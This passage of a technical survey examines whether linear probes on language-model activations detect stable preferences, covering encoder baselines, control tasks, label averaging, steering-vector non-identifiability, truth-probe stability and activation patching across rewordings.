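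The test on new topics rules out a probe that has merely memorised an average for each topic, but the probe may still be reading broader features of content that topics share. A probe trained on coding tasks could place mathematics problems correctly because both have exact answers. A probe can also raise the pooled correlation by ranking whole topics correctly, even if it cannot rank the tasks within a topic. Researchers should therefore publish the correlation within each held-out topic as well.

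A more direct check compares the probe with one trained on a text encoder, the separate model that only represents content. In the earlier report, a probe trained on a small encoder reached a correlation of only 0.35 on new topics, against 0.82 for the probe on Gemma. Gilg and colleagues later trained a probe on a much stronger encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, to predict the same utilities. The probes on both language models still did better, and their advantage grew on new topics.

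In other tests, the encoder was about as good as the preference probe at separating true statements from false ones, and left-wing statements from right-wing ones. At the end of the user's message, it was better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. When Gilg and colleagues also supplied the model's reply, Gemma's readouts favoured the harmless versions by 4.52 points on average, and the encoder's favoured them by 3.23. The harmful and harmless versions had the same topic, so the encoder was detecting more than the topic. Content alone is enough to make these distinctions, so making them doesn't show that a probe detects a preference. The two probes differed most clearly when Gilg and colleagues changed the model's persona.

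The gap between probe and encoder only roughly measures how much evaluation a probe detects. It may overstate the amount, because a model with 27 or 122 billion parameters probably represents content in more detail than an encoder with 8 billion, and the extra detail would improve prediction even without any evaluation. It may also understate the amount. Gilg and colleagues point out that training on utilities can lead the encoder probe to pick up evaluative features too, since such features are useful for representing language in general.

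The results by layer also suggest that shallow features explain much of the probes' accuracy. Probes at layer 2 of Gemma already reach a correlation of about 0.6, when the network has done very little processing. Accuracy then rises gradually to a plateau around layers 26 to 35. A sudden rise would be more likely if evaluation happened at one identifiable stage.

### Other task pools and other directions

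If the probe has found a property of the model, training it on different tasks should give a similar direction. Gilg and colleagues left out each of the five task sources in turn and refitted both the utilities and the Gemma probe. They compared the resulting directions by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Source left out | Training tasks left | Correlation with original utilities | Cosine with original direction |
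|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (ChatGPT requests) | 3,001 | 0.945 | 0.830 |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 3,000 | 0.931 | 0.705 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 2,996 | 0.935 | 0.748 |
| BailBench (harmful requests) | 3,600 | 0.990 | 0.959 |
| STRESS-TEST (value conflicts) | 3,398 | 0.974 | 0.801 |

Two random directions in a space of 5,376 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.01 or 0.02 of zero, so these directions are clearly related. But a cosine of 0.705 is an angle of 45 degrees, even though the refit kept three quarters of the original tasks. Two research groups using entirely different tasks should expect less agreement. Removing the BailBench tasks changed the direction least, whereas it should have changed it most if the direction mainly separated harmful requests from harmless ones. This test is not conclusive, because BailBench supplied only a tenth of the training tasks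 and some of the value-conflict tasks also involve harm.

Gilg and colleagues also found that several directions predict the same preferences. They removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and then repeated this. On familiar topics, the new probes predicted almost as well as the original. On new topics, the correlation collapsed after the first removal. They conclude that the later directions encode features tied to particular topics, and they claim only that a preference direction exists, not that it is unique. Accuracy on familiar topics is therefore weak evidence of what a probe reads, because directions that fail on a new topic can achieve it too.

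### Control tasks with random labels

A probe can sometimes learn labels that have nothing to do with the property it is supposed to detect. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that identify parts of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) sets out their recipe in two steps: give each word in the vocabulary a random tag, then relabel the whole text with those tags. "Walk" might become an adverb wherever it occurs. A probe of the same kind is then trained on the random tags, which have no connection with grammar, and

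selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Low selectivity means the probe may have achieved its accuracy by memorising. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective on this task than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

Later work disputes how to interpret the control. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the control an unnatural task, best solved by a probe that only memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although other tests suggested that it was highly selective. One explanation is that activations encode which word is present, which is all a probe needs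 to learn the random tags. A high control score may therefore reflect what the activations contain as well as what the probe can memorise.

A useful control for a preference probe has to preserve the structure that the probe might exploit. Giving every task its own random utility would remove that structure, because nothing would connect the training tasks with new ones. The correlation on new tasks would then be close to zero however much the probe had memorised. Gilg and colleagues already covered the risk of memorisation by testing their probe on new tasks.

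*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides a model for such a control. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Success depends partly on where in the chain the activation comes from, so the researchers trained new probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 original probes had a higher AUC than their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random successful patch above a random unsuccessful one.

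The same design would work for preferences if the researcher shuffled the utilities among tasks in the same topic and retrained the probe. Shuffling preserves each topic's average but breaks the link between individual tasks and their utilities, so any advantage of the original probe must come from differences within topics. With policy statements, the researcher could shuffle labels among statements about transport, for example, and separately among statements about health. Even a clear advantage would not show whether the probe detects evaluation or finer details of content.

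### Labels that are already averages

Fitted utilities are much steadier than the choices behind them. In the earlier report, utilities from three new rounds of choices correlated at 0.94 with the original utilities, before any probe was involved. If a score based on 15 comparisons has a reliability of 0.94, the formula for averaging implies that a single comparison has a reliability of about 0.51:

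0.51 / (0.51 + 0.49/15) ≈ 0.94

This estimate is rough because it treats the comparisons as independent and equally informative, but it shows how large the effect of averaging can be. Averaging makes the utilities stable before they are used as labels to train the probe. A researcher who compares the probe's readouts with single choices will therefore find the readouts far steadier, and may mistake the effect of averaging for a stable preference that the model's choices express badly.

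Readouts have another built-in advantage, since they involve no sampling. A fair comparison would set them against the probability of each answer.

Averaging can also hide cyclic preferences. If a model always prefers the maths problem to the poem, the poem to the recipe, and the recipe to the maths problem, all three get the same utility. A probe trained on these utilities would predict indifference, although the model has a firm preference in every pair.

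Adding paraphrases to the training set makes the problem worse if all wordings of an item share one label. For an item with label u and readouts r₁ to rₙ, with mean r̄, the squared error splits into two parts:

Σ (u − rₖ)² = n(u − r̄)² + Σ (rₖ − r̄)²

The last term is the spread of the readouts across wordings, which the regression penalizes. If the label is 5 and two wordings give readouts of 6 and 4, the mean is right and the whole error of 2 comes from the spread. Training therefore favors a probe whose readouts don't vary with wording, whether or not wording changes the model's preference. Gilg and colleagues did not have this problem when training their probes, because each task had only one wording.

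They did test their probes on utilities from a separate round of choices. This shows that the probes had not merely fitted chance variation in one round, but the new utilities were averages too. The probes look worse when measured by accuracy on pairs than by correlation. In the earlier report, the Gemma probe predicted which of two tasks the model would choose with 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. If most of those pairs had similar utilities, as the selection method was designed to produce, much higher accuracy may not have been possible.

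To test whether the readout is steadier than the answers, a researcher should fit the probe to separate labels for each wording and test it on wordings left out of training. If the labels differ between wordings and the readout changes with them, the probe has picked up a dependence on context that averaging the labels would have hidden.

### True and false statements

Gilg and colleagues also applied their probes to 500 true and 500 false common-sense statements about facts that both models reliably get right. They trained the probes only on task choices, yet readouts were higher on average for true statements than for false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations for Gemma and 1.27 for Qwen. If the readouts follow bell curves of equal width, a random true statement gets a higher readout than a random false one about 91% of the time for Gemma and 82% for Qwen.

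Gilg and colleagues treat this as evidence that the direction generalises. The result could reflect a preference, because they presented the statements as things for the model to say, and an assistant may prefer saying true things. The direction could also represent something broader, such as approval or agreement. They cite Lu, Song and Wang (2025), who found a single axis in another model that controlled judgements about value, sentiment and truth. A third possible explanation is that the true and false statements differ in content, since the text encoder separated them about as well.

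On all three explanations, a high readout does not necessarily mean that the model favours the policy or task. For example, the car question might be worded "Closing city centres to cars helps local shops." If the model represents this claim as false, the readout could fall even though its evaluation of the policy has not changed. A researcher can test for this by comparing a statement that is true but unwelcome, such as "Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year", with one that is false but welcome, such as "No child goes hungry any more". If the readout is higher for the statement about malaria, it follows truth more closely than desirability.

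### Viewpoints the model can recognise

Some researchers have trained probes on political views, usually with labels that describe people or texts rather than the model. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) probed attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. Its labels were scores that place members of the US Congress on a liberal–conservative scale according to their votes. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts. The best probe classified the texts with an accuracy of 0.90. Picking the best of so many probes may have raised that figure slightly by luck, but several layers had heads above 0.80.

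*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) trained probes on the same model to predict the author's party from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18 the probe reached an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 with cross-validation, which tests it on tweets left out of training. When asked directly for the author's party, the model was right 64.4% of the time. As Tam notes, AUC and accuracy are on different scales. If the readouts were bell-shaped and the parties equally represented, the reported separation would correspond to an accuracy of roughly 83% to 87%, still well above that of the model's answers. The activations therefore contain information about the author that the answers do not express.

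However, this information concerns the author of the text. A historian can tell a Whig pamphlet from a Tory one without being a Whig or a Tory, and a model trained on political writing needs the same skill to continue a text in the right style. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) derives its "political opinion vectors" from differences between activations for left-wing and right-wing statements. These differences show how the model distinguishes the two sides, which a model with no political preferences could also do.

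Tam's attempts to change the model's output along the partisan direction fit this reading. When Tam pushed the model to the right, it completed the phrase "Medicare for All would" with an invented quotation from a Republican congressman who called the programme a nightmare for taxpayers. For other prompts, it cited think tanks and named politicians associated with the chosen side. This looks more like imitation of partisans than a change in the model's own opinion, although the two are hard to distinguish from output alone. Some completions still had an obvious political slant after Tam removed the direction, which Tam suggests may be because other directions carry part of the model's stance.

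To distinguish a model's stance from its knowledge of stances, a researcher needs labels from the model's own answers and items for which the two explanations predict different readouts. If a model agrees with 80% of left-wing statements and 20% of right-wing ones, a probe that only detects whether a statement is left-wing or right-wing will predict the model's answer 80% of the time. The researcher can test the probe on the remaining 20%, which are the left-wing statements the model rejects and the right-wing ones it accepts. A probe for the model's stance should give the same kind of readout on right-wing statements the model accepts as on left-wing statements it accepts.

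The probes in Gilg and colleagues' study avoid the simplest form of this problem because their labels come from the model's own choices, but a subtler form remains. In the earlier report, activations from Gemma before it was trained as an assistant predicted the finished assistant's preferences on new topics with a correlation of 0.63. At that stage, the model presumably had no assistant's preferences to represent. It may have learned from its training text what people and fictional characters tend to like, or it may represent descriptive features that correlate with being preferred. The earlier report compares the second possibility to an animal representing that an action leads to food without wanting the food. Training Gemma as an assistant raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.82, and this increase is better evidence of a preference than the full 0.82.

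### When a probe does better than the answer

The noise hypothesis depends on there being cases where a model has made a judgement but its answer expresses that judgement badly. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, by Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), provides the best evidence that such cases exist. They asked models which of two texts was better, or which of two story endings made more sense, and compared the models' answers with probe readouts.

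Their method removes much of the shared content before training. They completed each comparison twice, once with "Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2" as the preferred option, and saved the activation at the final token. After subtracting the average activation for each version, they took the difference between the two. Everything that the versions have in common, including most of the content of the texts, cancels out. The probe then gives

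P(Choice 1 is better) = σ( w · (x₁ − x₂) )

where x₁ and x₂ are the centred activations and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability.

Maiya and colleagues trained some of these probes on labelled examples. For others they used no labels and took the direction along which the differences varied most. The second method matters for the noise hypothesis because any stability in a label-free probe cannot come from the labels. Across six collections of texts and four families of models, the label-free probes agreed with human raters or correct answers more often than the models' own answers did, in every case except one very small model. Probes on small models usually did better than the answers of much larger models in the same family.

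Position bias does not explain the gap, because Maiya and colleagues asked each question in both orders and averaged the probabilities. Sampling does not explain it either, because they read the probabilities directly. The label-free probes also worked on new kinds of text. A probe fitted to comparisons of news summaries chose the right story ending with an F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, of 0.99. In a separate test on examples designed to mislead a judge, both probes and answers got worse, but the probes of Llama-3.1-70B lost less accuracy than its answers in all but one group of examples.

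Defenders of the noise hypothesis can therefore point to judgements that are present in the activations, hold up across tasks, and match an outside standard better than the model's answers do. It is hard to explain under the absence hypothesis how a direction found without labels could yield such judgements. The context-relative hypothesis does not predict them either, unless the question format itself changes the judgement.

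One of Maiya and colleagues' results weakens the argument. They removed the probe's direction from the final token at every layer while the model answered, and the model's F1 score changed by between −0.01 and 0.03. If the noise hypothesis is right, removing the internal judgement should change the answer. They suggest that other directions may carry the same information, or that the probe may detect how the model assesses a choice already written in the prompt, while the model uses different features to make the choice. If the second explanation is right, the model makes two judgements, and there is no reason to regard the answer as a noisy version of the probe's readout.

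### From right answers to values

Maiya and colleagues show that a model's answers can be a poor guide to the information in its activations. This also applies to values, because the gap arises when the model turns activations into answers, and it answers value questions through the same step. Contrast pairs can be used for values too. A researcher could complete the car question with "I agree" and "I disagree" and subtract one version's activations from the other's, which would remove much of the content that the two versions share.

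Maiya and colleagues could say that the probes gave better judgements because correct story endings and human ratings were available for comparison. A model's preferences cannot be checked this way. If the readout indicates that the model favours closing the centre to cars but its answer opposes the closure, no outside fact shows which reflects its real preference. Human opinion on the policy cannot settle this, since the question is what the model prefers.

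A probe trained on human judgements about values could also become very accurate at predicting what the raters value, because the model represents human opinions in detail, and reveal nothing about what the model values. Maiya and colleagues found that human labels improved probes more for judging qualities such as coherence and empathy than for choosing sensible story endings. They attribute this to the first task being subjective, so that labels help the probe match the raters.

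Predicting the model's later behaviour can partly replace the missing standard. The researcher takes the readout and the probability of "agree" from one wording of an item, and uses each to predict the model's answers to wordings not used in training. Both predictors should have the same training data, so that the probe has no unfair advantage. If the readout predicts the new answers better than both the probability and a text encoder do, the result supports the noise hypothesis. If the encoder does equally well, the result is compatible with absence. If the readout predicts well only for wordings that present the policy from the same side, the preference probably depends on context.

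Maiya and colleagues mention a difficulty that this test would also face. Earlier studies found that telling a model to act in a role, such as a professor, can change how well a probe works. For factual questions, researchers can treat such a change as a failure of the probe, because the facts stay the same across roles. But a preference might change with the role, so a change in the readout could be either a failure of the probe or a correct measurement.

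## Comparing representations across wordings

A researcher can use a trained probe to take a readout for every wording of an item and check whether the readouts vary less than the model's answers. Studies of this kind often report that a representation is stable, but it can be stable in one sense and not in another. "Stable" can mean that different prompts lead to the same direction, that an item gets the same readout under every wording, or that the items keep the same order across wordings.

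### Direction, readouts and order

To compare directions, a researcher trains one probe on each kind of wording and computes the cosine of the angle between the resulting vectors w₁ and w₂:

cosine = (w₁ · w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

where ‖w‖ is the length of a vector.

Comparing readouts requires a yardstick, because the scale of a probe is arbitrary and a change of 0.1 may be large or small. The usual yardstick is how far apart different items lie:

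readout stability = between-item variance / (between-item variance + within-item variance)

The between-item variance is the variance of the items' mean readouts. The within-item variance is the variance of an item's readouts across its wordings, averaged over items. These two variances go into the earlier formula for reliability, applied to one wording and without the sampling term, since a readout involves no random draw.

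Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar the rankings of the items are under two wordings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The invented readouts below, for four items under two wordings, show how the measures can disagree.

| Case | Wording A | Wording B | Cosine | Readout stability | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
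| Common shift | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 0.36 | 1 |
| One distant item | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 9.0 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 9.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| Two probes | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the common shift, one probe reads both wordings, and wording B raises every readout by three without changing the order of the items. In the case with one distant item, the four items might be three traffic policies and preventing a death, whose readout is far from the other three. That distant item supplies nearly all the between-item variance, so the readouts look almost perfectly stable even though the three policies have reversed their order.

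In the last case, the activations of the four items are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4) under both wordings. The probe trained on wording A has the direction (1, 0), so its readout is the first number. The probe trained on wording B has the direction (0, 1), so its readout is the second. The two probes give the same readout for every item, even though their directions are at right angles.

Which measure matters depends on the question the model is asked. A choice between two options depends on the difference between their readouts, so shifting both by the same amount doesn't change the choice. If the model has to agree or disagree with a single proposal, its answer may depend on whether the readout passes a fixed threshold. In that case, a shift common to all proposals could change many answers.

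A stable direction is the weakest evidence about the three hypotheses, because the readouts along it can still change. The noise hypothesis also requires the readouts, or at least their order, to stay the same across wordings.

### Different directions with similar average effects

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compares directions obtained from different prompts. The thesis uses Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of questions, with each set covering one behaviour. One set tests for short-sightedness with questions such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Braun ran the model on each question twice, once with the short-sighted answer filled in and once with the other answer, and took the difference between the two runs' activations at layer 13. The steering vector is the average of 250 of these differences.

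Braun then varied whether the training prompts included the answer, an instruction to show the behaviour, and five worked examples. Seven combinations were usable.

| Vectors compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| All pairs of different prompt types | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| Both types have the answer filled in | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Neither type has the answer filled in | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| Same prompt type, new sample of 200 or more examples | above 0.99 |

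The last row shows that sampling error did not cause the low cosines. Despite the low cosines, all seven types of vector raised the odds of the targeted answer on average, and none was clearly better than the rest. A behaviour that was easy to steer with one type was usually easy to steer with the others, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types.

The similarity is weaker for individual questions. Depending on the prompt type, 29% to 43% of questions moved in the wrong direction. When Braun compared the effects of two prompt types question by question, the correlations ranged widely and some were negative. The vectors may therefore have similar average effects but work on different questions. Braun suggests that each vector is a different linear approximation to one behaviour that the model represents non-linearly. The vectors could also correspond to partly different things, such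 as giving a short-sighted answer and following an instruction to be short-sighted.

A cosine of 0.07 does not measure the effect of rewording a question, because the prompt types differ in much more than wording, including where Braun took the activation. It comes from the answer letter when the prompt includes the answer, and otherwise from the position before, where the model has yet to choose. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, show that the method of finding a direction matters too. They had Llama 3.3 70B respond as 406 fictional characters and looked for directions matching five personality traits. Directions fitted to the trait scores agreed reasonably well between token positions, but the directions along which the activations varied most were nearly at right angles between positions. A fair comparison of wordings therefore needs the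 same position, layer and fitting method throughout.

A high cosine can also mislead, because averaging makes a direction reproducible even if the individual examples disagree. For the behaviours hardest to steer in Braun's data, the typical difference from a single example was more than four times as long as the steering vector, because differences pointing different ways partly cancelled in the average. If the differences were equally long, a ratio of four would mean an average cosine of only 0.25 between a single example and the vector. Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all characters with the same trait score before fitting, and report that this gave the same directions across prompts. Researchers should therefore publish how well individual examples agree with the average direction. In Braun's data, this agreement also predicted how reliably a vector steered.

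### Why different vectors can act alike

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical reason. A quantity is non-identifiable if different values of it would produce the same observations. For a small steering strength c, adding c·v to an activation changes the model's output scores by roughly

change in scores ≈ c · J · v

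where J, the Jacobian, is a table of how strongly each output score responds to each number in the activation. Suppose there is a direction v₀ to which the scores do not respond, so that J · v₀ = 0. Then

J · (v + v₀) = J · v

and the two vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The directions with this property form the null space of J. Because v₀ can have any length, infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

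For example, if the output depends only on the first of two numbers, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 3) change the output equally, although their cosine similarity is 0.32. Replacing the second vector with (1, 10) lowers the similarity to 0.10 but has the same effect on the output.

The argument is sound within its approximation, but in a real model J changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on the next. A vocabulary also contains more tokens than an activation contains numbers, so every direction could in principle affect some score. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that most directions matter very little in practice. As evidence, they report that activations in Llama-3.1-8B varied appreciably along about 60 of 4,096 directions over 200 prompts. This count measures which activations occur rather than which changes the later layers would ignore,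 and they acknowledge that they did not verify the connection between the two.

They also tested five traits, such as formality and politeness, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each trait they computed one vector as a difference of averages and another as the direction of greatest variation. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. Automatic classifiers still gave the steered texts similar scores, with average differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation or less.

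The pair at −0.54 is puzzling. A direction of greatest variation has no natural sign, so its reverse, at +0.54, would have been equally valid. In the linear approximation, a vector and its reverse have opposite effects. If the vector at −0.54 had the same effect as the other vector in the pair, its reverse would have the opposite effect despite being geometrically closer to that other vector. The scores would also be similar if neither vector changed the classifier's output much.

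A check on the output scores themselves is less favourable. Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random vector at right angles to the steering vector and of the same length. In Qwen, this moved the scores 85% to 105% as far as the steering vector had, and in Llama 54% to 84%. The added vectors were therefore outside the null space, since a vector inside it would have left the scores unchanged.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the scores moved even further when they replaced the steering vector with a random one. But the replacement removes the steering vector's effect as well as adding a random one. Two unrelated changes of equal size combine to √2 times either one, so the addition alone should move the scores about 0.71 times as far as the replacement. They found ratios of 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen. Their experiments are a useful warning that classifiers can fail to distinguish quite different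 interventions, but they do not show that the interventions are equivalent.

For preference probes, the consequence is that a low cosine between two wordings does not prove that the model has no common representation. It is more informative to run both probes on the same activations and correlate their readouts:

correlation of readouts = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √( w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂ )

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. The formula is a cosine that ignores directions in which the activations do not vary. For the two probes in the table above it gives 1, although their plain cosine is 0. It can also expose a misleadingly high cosine. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if only the second number varies between items, their readouts are perfectly opposed.

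### Truth and knowledge as test cases

Facts make a good test for these measures because the correct answer is the same for every wording. If two of a model's answers disagree about whether Surat is in India, one of them is wrong. Much of this work builds on *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which reported that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements along a direction.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, asked how firmly such a direction separates true statements from the rest. They trained a probe, relabelled some statements that are neither true nor false as true, retrained it, and counted how many true statements it no longer classified as true. Some of the relabelled statements concerned invented places and words, such as the city of Norminsk, and others came from well-known fiction, such as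 statements about Bikini Bottom. The current version of the paper, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), extends the study from 16 models to 21 and adds a test of the models' answers when 100 of the untrue statements are placed before each question.

The retrained probes lost fewer than 2% of true statements about cities, 4% about medicines and 8% about word meanings. The models' answers changed much more. After 100 statements about invented cities, the median model no longer accepted about half of the true city statements it had accepted before. After statements about fictional cities, it no longer accepted 17% to 27% of them.

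The experiment cannot show that the models kept their beliefs internally while their answers changed, because its two tests change different things. The probe test changes only the labels used to train the probe, so the activations of the true statements stay the same. In the answer test, the 100 extra statements change the activations themselves. A fairer comparison would apply the original probe, without retraining, to the true statements with the 100 extra statements in front. If the probe still classified the true statements as true while the model denied them, the result would match what the noise hypothesis predicts.

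Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, changed the questions. They put 4,411 facts and mathematical problems to 16 models in 76,766 versions, which they had paraphrased, reformatted, placed in a longer context or translated. They recorded the activation just before the answer and averaged it over the versions of each kind. To separate changes that affect all items from changes specific to one, they allowed the whole set of activations for each kind of version to shift, rotate and change scale until it matched the original questions as closely as possible. They divided the movement that remained by the typical distance between two items of the same kind, and converted this drift into a score:

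stability = 1 / (1 + drift)

A score of 0.5 means an item has moved as far as the typical distance between two different items. For factual questions, nine of the 16 models scored below 0.5 on average. The pattern of distances between items was more stable than their individual positions. When Shi and colleagues ranked all pairs of items by distance, the rankings correlated at 0.80 to 0.92 between kinds of version.

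The matching step used by Shi and colleagues removed 93% to 96% of the squared movement. A fixed probe does not rotate with the activations, so this movement can still affect its readouts. A researcher who finds unstable readouts should check whether a common shift or rotation explains them before concluding that the model's evaluation has changed.

Shi and colleagues also included a control that preference studies could copy. They compared rewordings with edits that swapped the fact for another of the same kind and similar length. Across three models, replacing the fact lowered the stability score by 0.44 to 0.47, while adding a prefix or rewording the question lowered it by 0.12 to 0.27. For the car question, the equivalent edit is "Cities should open their centres to private cars", which keeps the topic but reverses the policy. If a probe's readout is nearly the same for this sentence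 as for the original, the readout's stability across paraphrases comes from the topic.

Among facts that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in their original form, it answered those with stable activations correctly 83.8% of the time on new kinds of version, compared with 66.3% for the rest. However, this gap could arise because some types of fact are easier than others. When Shi and colleagues used the model, the type of fact and the kind of version to predict changes of answer, adding the item's own drift improved the AUC by only 0.012.

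Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, found a similarly modest connection. They used a probe to estimate the probability of a statement P after another statement x, in sentences of the form "Given x, P". The stability of P is the share of statements x, among those the model does not reject, for which the estimate stays above a threshold. They matched statements that the model believed equally strongly without x, then had a user dispute them. The model's support moved more for the less stable statements in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the confidence interval for the difference lay entirely above zero in only 11. A second way of estimating the conditional probabilities gave rankings that correlated positively with the first in every combination, but the absolute values were very different, so here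 too the rankings were more reliable than the values.

### How much four steady readouts prove

Suppose a probe gives these readouts for the car question:

| Wording | Readout | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Close their centres to private cars | 0.62 | Agree |
| Stop private motorists from driving in | 0.58 | Disagree |
| It is private cars that cities should keep out | 0.60 | Agree |
| What cities should do is close their centres | 0.64 | Agree |

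The four readouts have a mean of 0.61 and a variance of 0.0005. If the between-item variance is 0.04, readout stability is 0.99. If all the policies on the list have similar readouts and the between-item variance is also 0.0005, readout stability is only 0.50, and the four readouts would no longer count as steady.

The motorist wording has the lowest readout, which could be a coincidence. But if the model agrees whenever the readout exceeds 0.59, the answers follow the readouts exactly, and the small drop is what the context-relative hypothesis predicts. The researcher can check this by using other items to estimate how much a change of 0.04 alters the probability that the model agrees.

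Suppose the change turns out to be far too small to matter. The readouts are then steady while the answers are not, as the noise hypothesis predicts. A content-reading probe would give the same result, however, and Bayes' rule shows how much this weakens the evidence. If steady readouts have a probability of 0.95 under noise and 0.85 under absence, and a researcher starts with even odds between the two, then

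P(noise | steady) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) = 0.53

These probabilities are illustrative, but any realistic figure for absence will be high as long as the wordings share their content.

Testing more items adds less evidence than multiplying their likelihood ratios would suggest. Steady readouts are 1.12 times as likely under noise as under absence, so 50 items would give odds of about 260 to 1 if they were independent under each hypothesis. But they all go through the same probe, and if that probe detects topics, it will give steady readouts for all 50.

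Steady readouts can be stronger evidence against the context-relative hypothesis. If a researcher starts with equal probabilities for all three hypotheses and gives steady readouts a probability of 0.4 under this one, the updated probabilities are 0.43 for noise, 0.39 for absence and 0.18 for context-relative preference. But 0.4 is reasonable only if the wordings differ in a way that could plausibly change a preference. There is no reason to expect a context-dependent preference to change just because a sentence is in the passive.

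### A test on unseen wordings

A better test would be one that a content-reading probe usually fails. Suppose the probability of passing is 0.7 if a stable value lies beneath the noisy outputs and 0.1 if there is no stable value. A pass would then raise the probability of a stable value from 0.5 to 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88.

| Result | Probability under noise | Probability under absence | Probability of noise, from even odds |
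|---|---|---|---|
| Readouts steady | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Readouts not steady | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Better test succeeds | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| Better test fails | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

With these figures, unsteady readouts are as strong evidence against the noise explanation as failing the better test is. Checking stability is therefore a worthwhile first step, since it takes little effort and a bad result is informative.

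Comparing how well the readout, the answer and the text encoder predict answers to unseen wordings can serve as the better test. Two additions make it harder for a content-reading probe to pass. First, the researcher sets aside whole policies as well as kinds of wording, so that the probe cannot rely on what it learned about a policy in training. Second, the researcher checks whether adding the readout to the other two predictors improves the prediction, and whether it does so by more than adding readouts shuffled among policies on the same topic. Shi and colleagues used part of this design when they measured stability on some kinds of version and accuracy on another.

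The noise hypothesis also implies roughly how large the improvement should be. For Gemma-3-4B and the passive, a single answer had an estimated reliability of 0.74 in the earlier analysis, so the answers to two wordings should correlate at about 0.74. If a readout measured the same preference with a reliability of 0.97, it should correlate with the answer to a new wording at √(0.97 × 0.74), or about 0.85. An improvement from 0.74 to 0.85 would be easy to detect with a few hundred policies. A much smaller improvement would suggest that the readout contains the same wording effects as the answer, or that it measures something other than the preference.

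The first probability is 0.7 rather than 1 because a probe may miss a real preference, and the second is 0.1 rather than 0 because a probe may succeed only because the encoder captures too little of the content. Success would not rule out the context-relative hypothesis, since a preference that depends on context also predicts answers to new wordings in the same context.

None of the studies discussed so far compares the variance of readouts with the variance of answers on the same value questions. A researcher could do this by running a preference probe on the original and rewritten policy statements from Huang and colleagues, then computing the share of the readouts' variance that comes from wording. For Gemma-3-4B's ratings, rewriting statements in the passive accounted for about a fifth of the variance. A clearly smaller share for the readouts would be direct evidence that they vary less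 with wording than the answers do, although a probe that detects the statements' content rather than the model's preferences could produce the same result.

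## Finding where in the network wording changes the answer

A readout depends on the layer it is taken from, and the three hypotheses make different predictions about the layers at which wording should change it. Suppose a model forms a stance on closing city centres to cars in its middle layers. The noise hypothesis gains support if that stance is the same for every wording and differences appear only near the end, where the network turns the stance into "agree" or "disagree". If the stance already differs between wordings when it first forms, that would weaken the hypothesis without refuting it. The model may have misread an awkward sentence, but the hypothesis's defenders would have to show that this happened.

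### Copying activations from the original statement

Huang and colleagues used activation patching to look for where in the network rewording changes the answer. They copied one activation at a time from a model's run on an original policy statement into its run on the reworded one. They did this in every layer for three kinds of activation: the output of the attention step, the output of the feed-forward step, and the block output, which is the residual stream as it leaves the layer. They patched only the final position of the prompt, just before the rating, because rewording changes the number of tokens, so earlier positions in the two prompts do not line up.

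To measure the effect, they compared the probabilities of the seven ratings. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is

distance(p, q) = Σ | P(d) − Q(d) |

where P(d) and Q(d) are the probabilities of a rating of d or lower, and the sum runs over the seven ratings. This is the average number of scale points by which probability has to move to turn one set into the other. The restoration score is then

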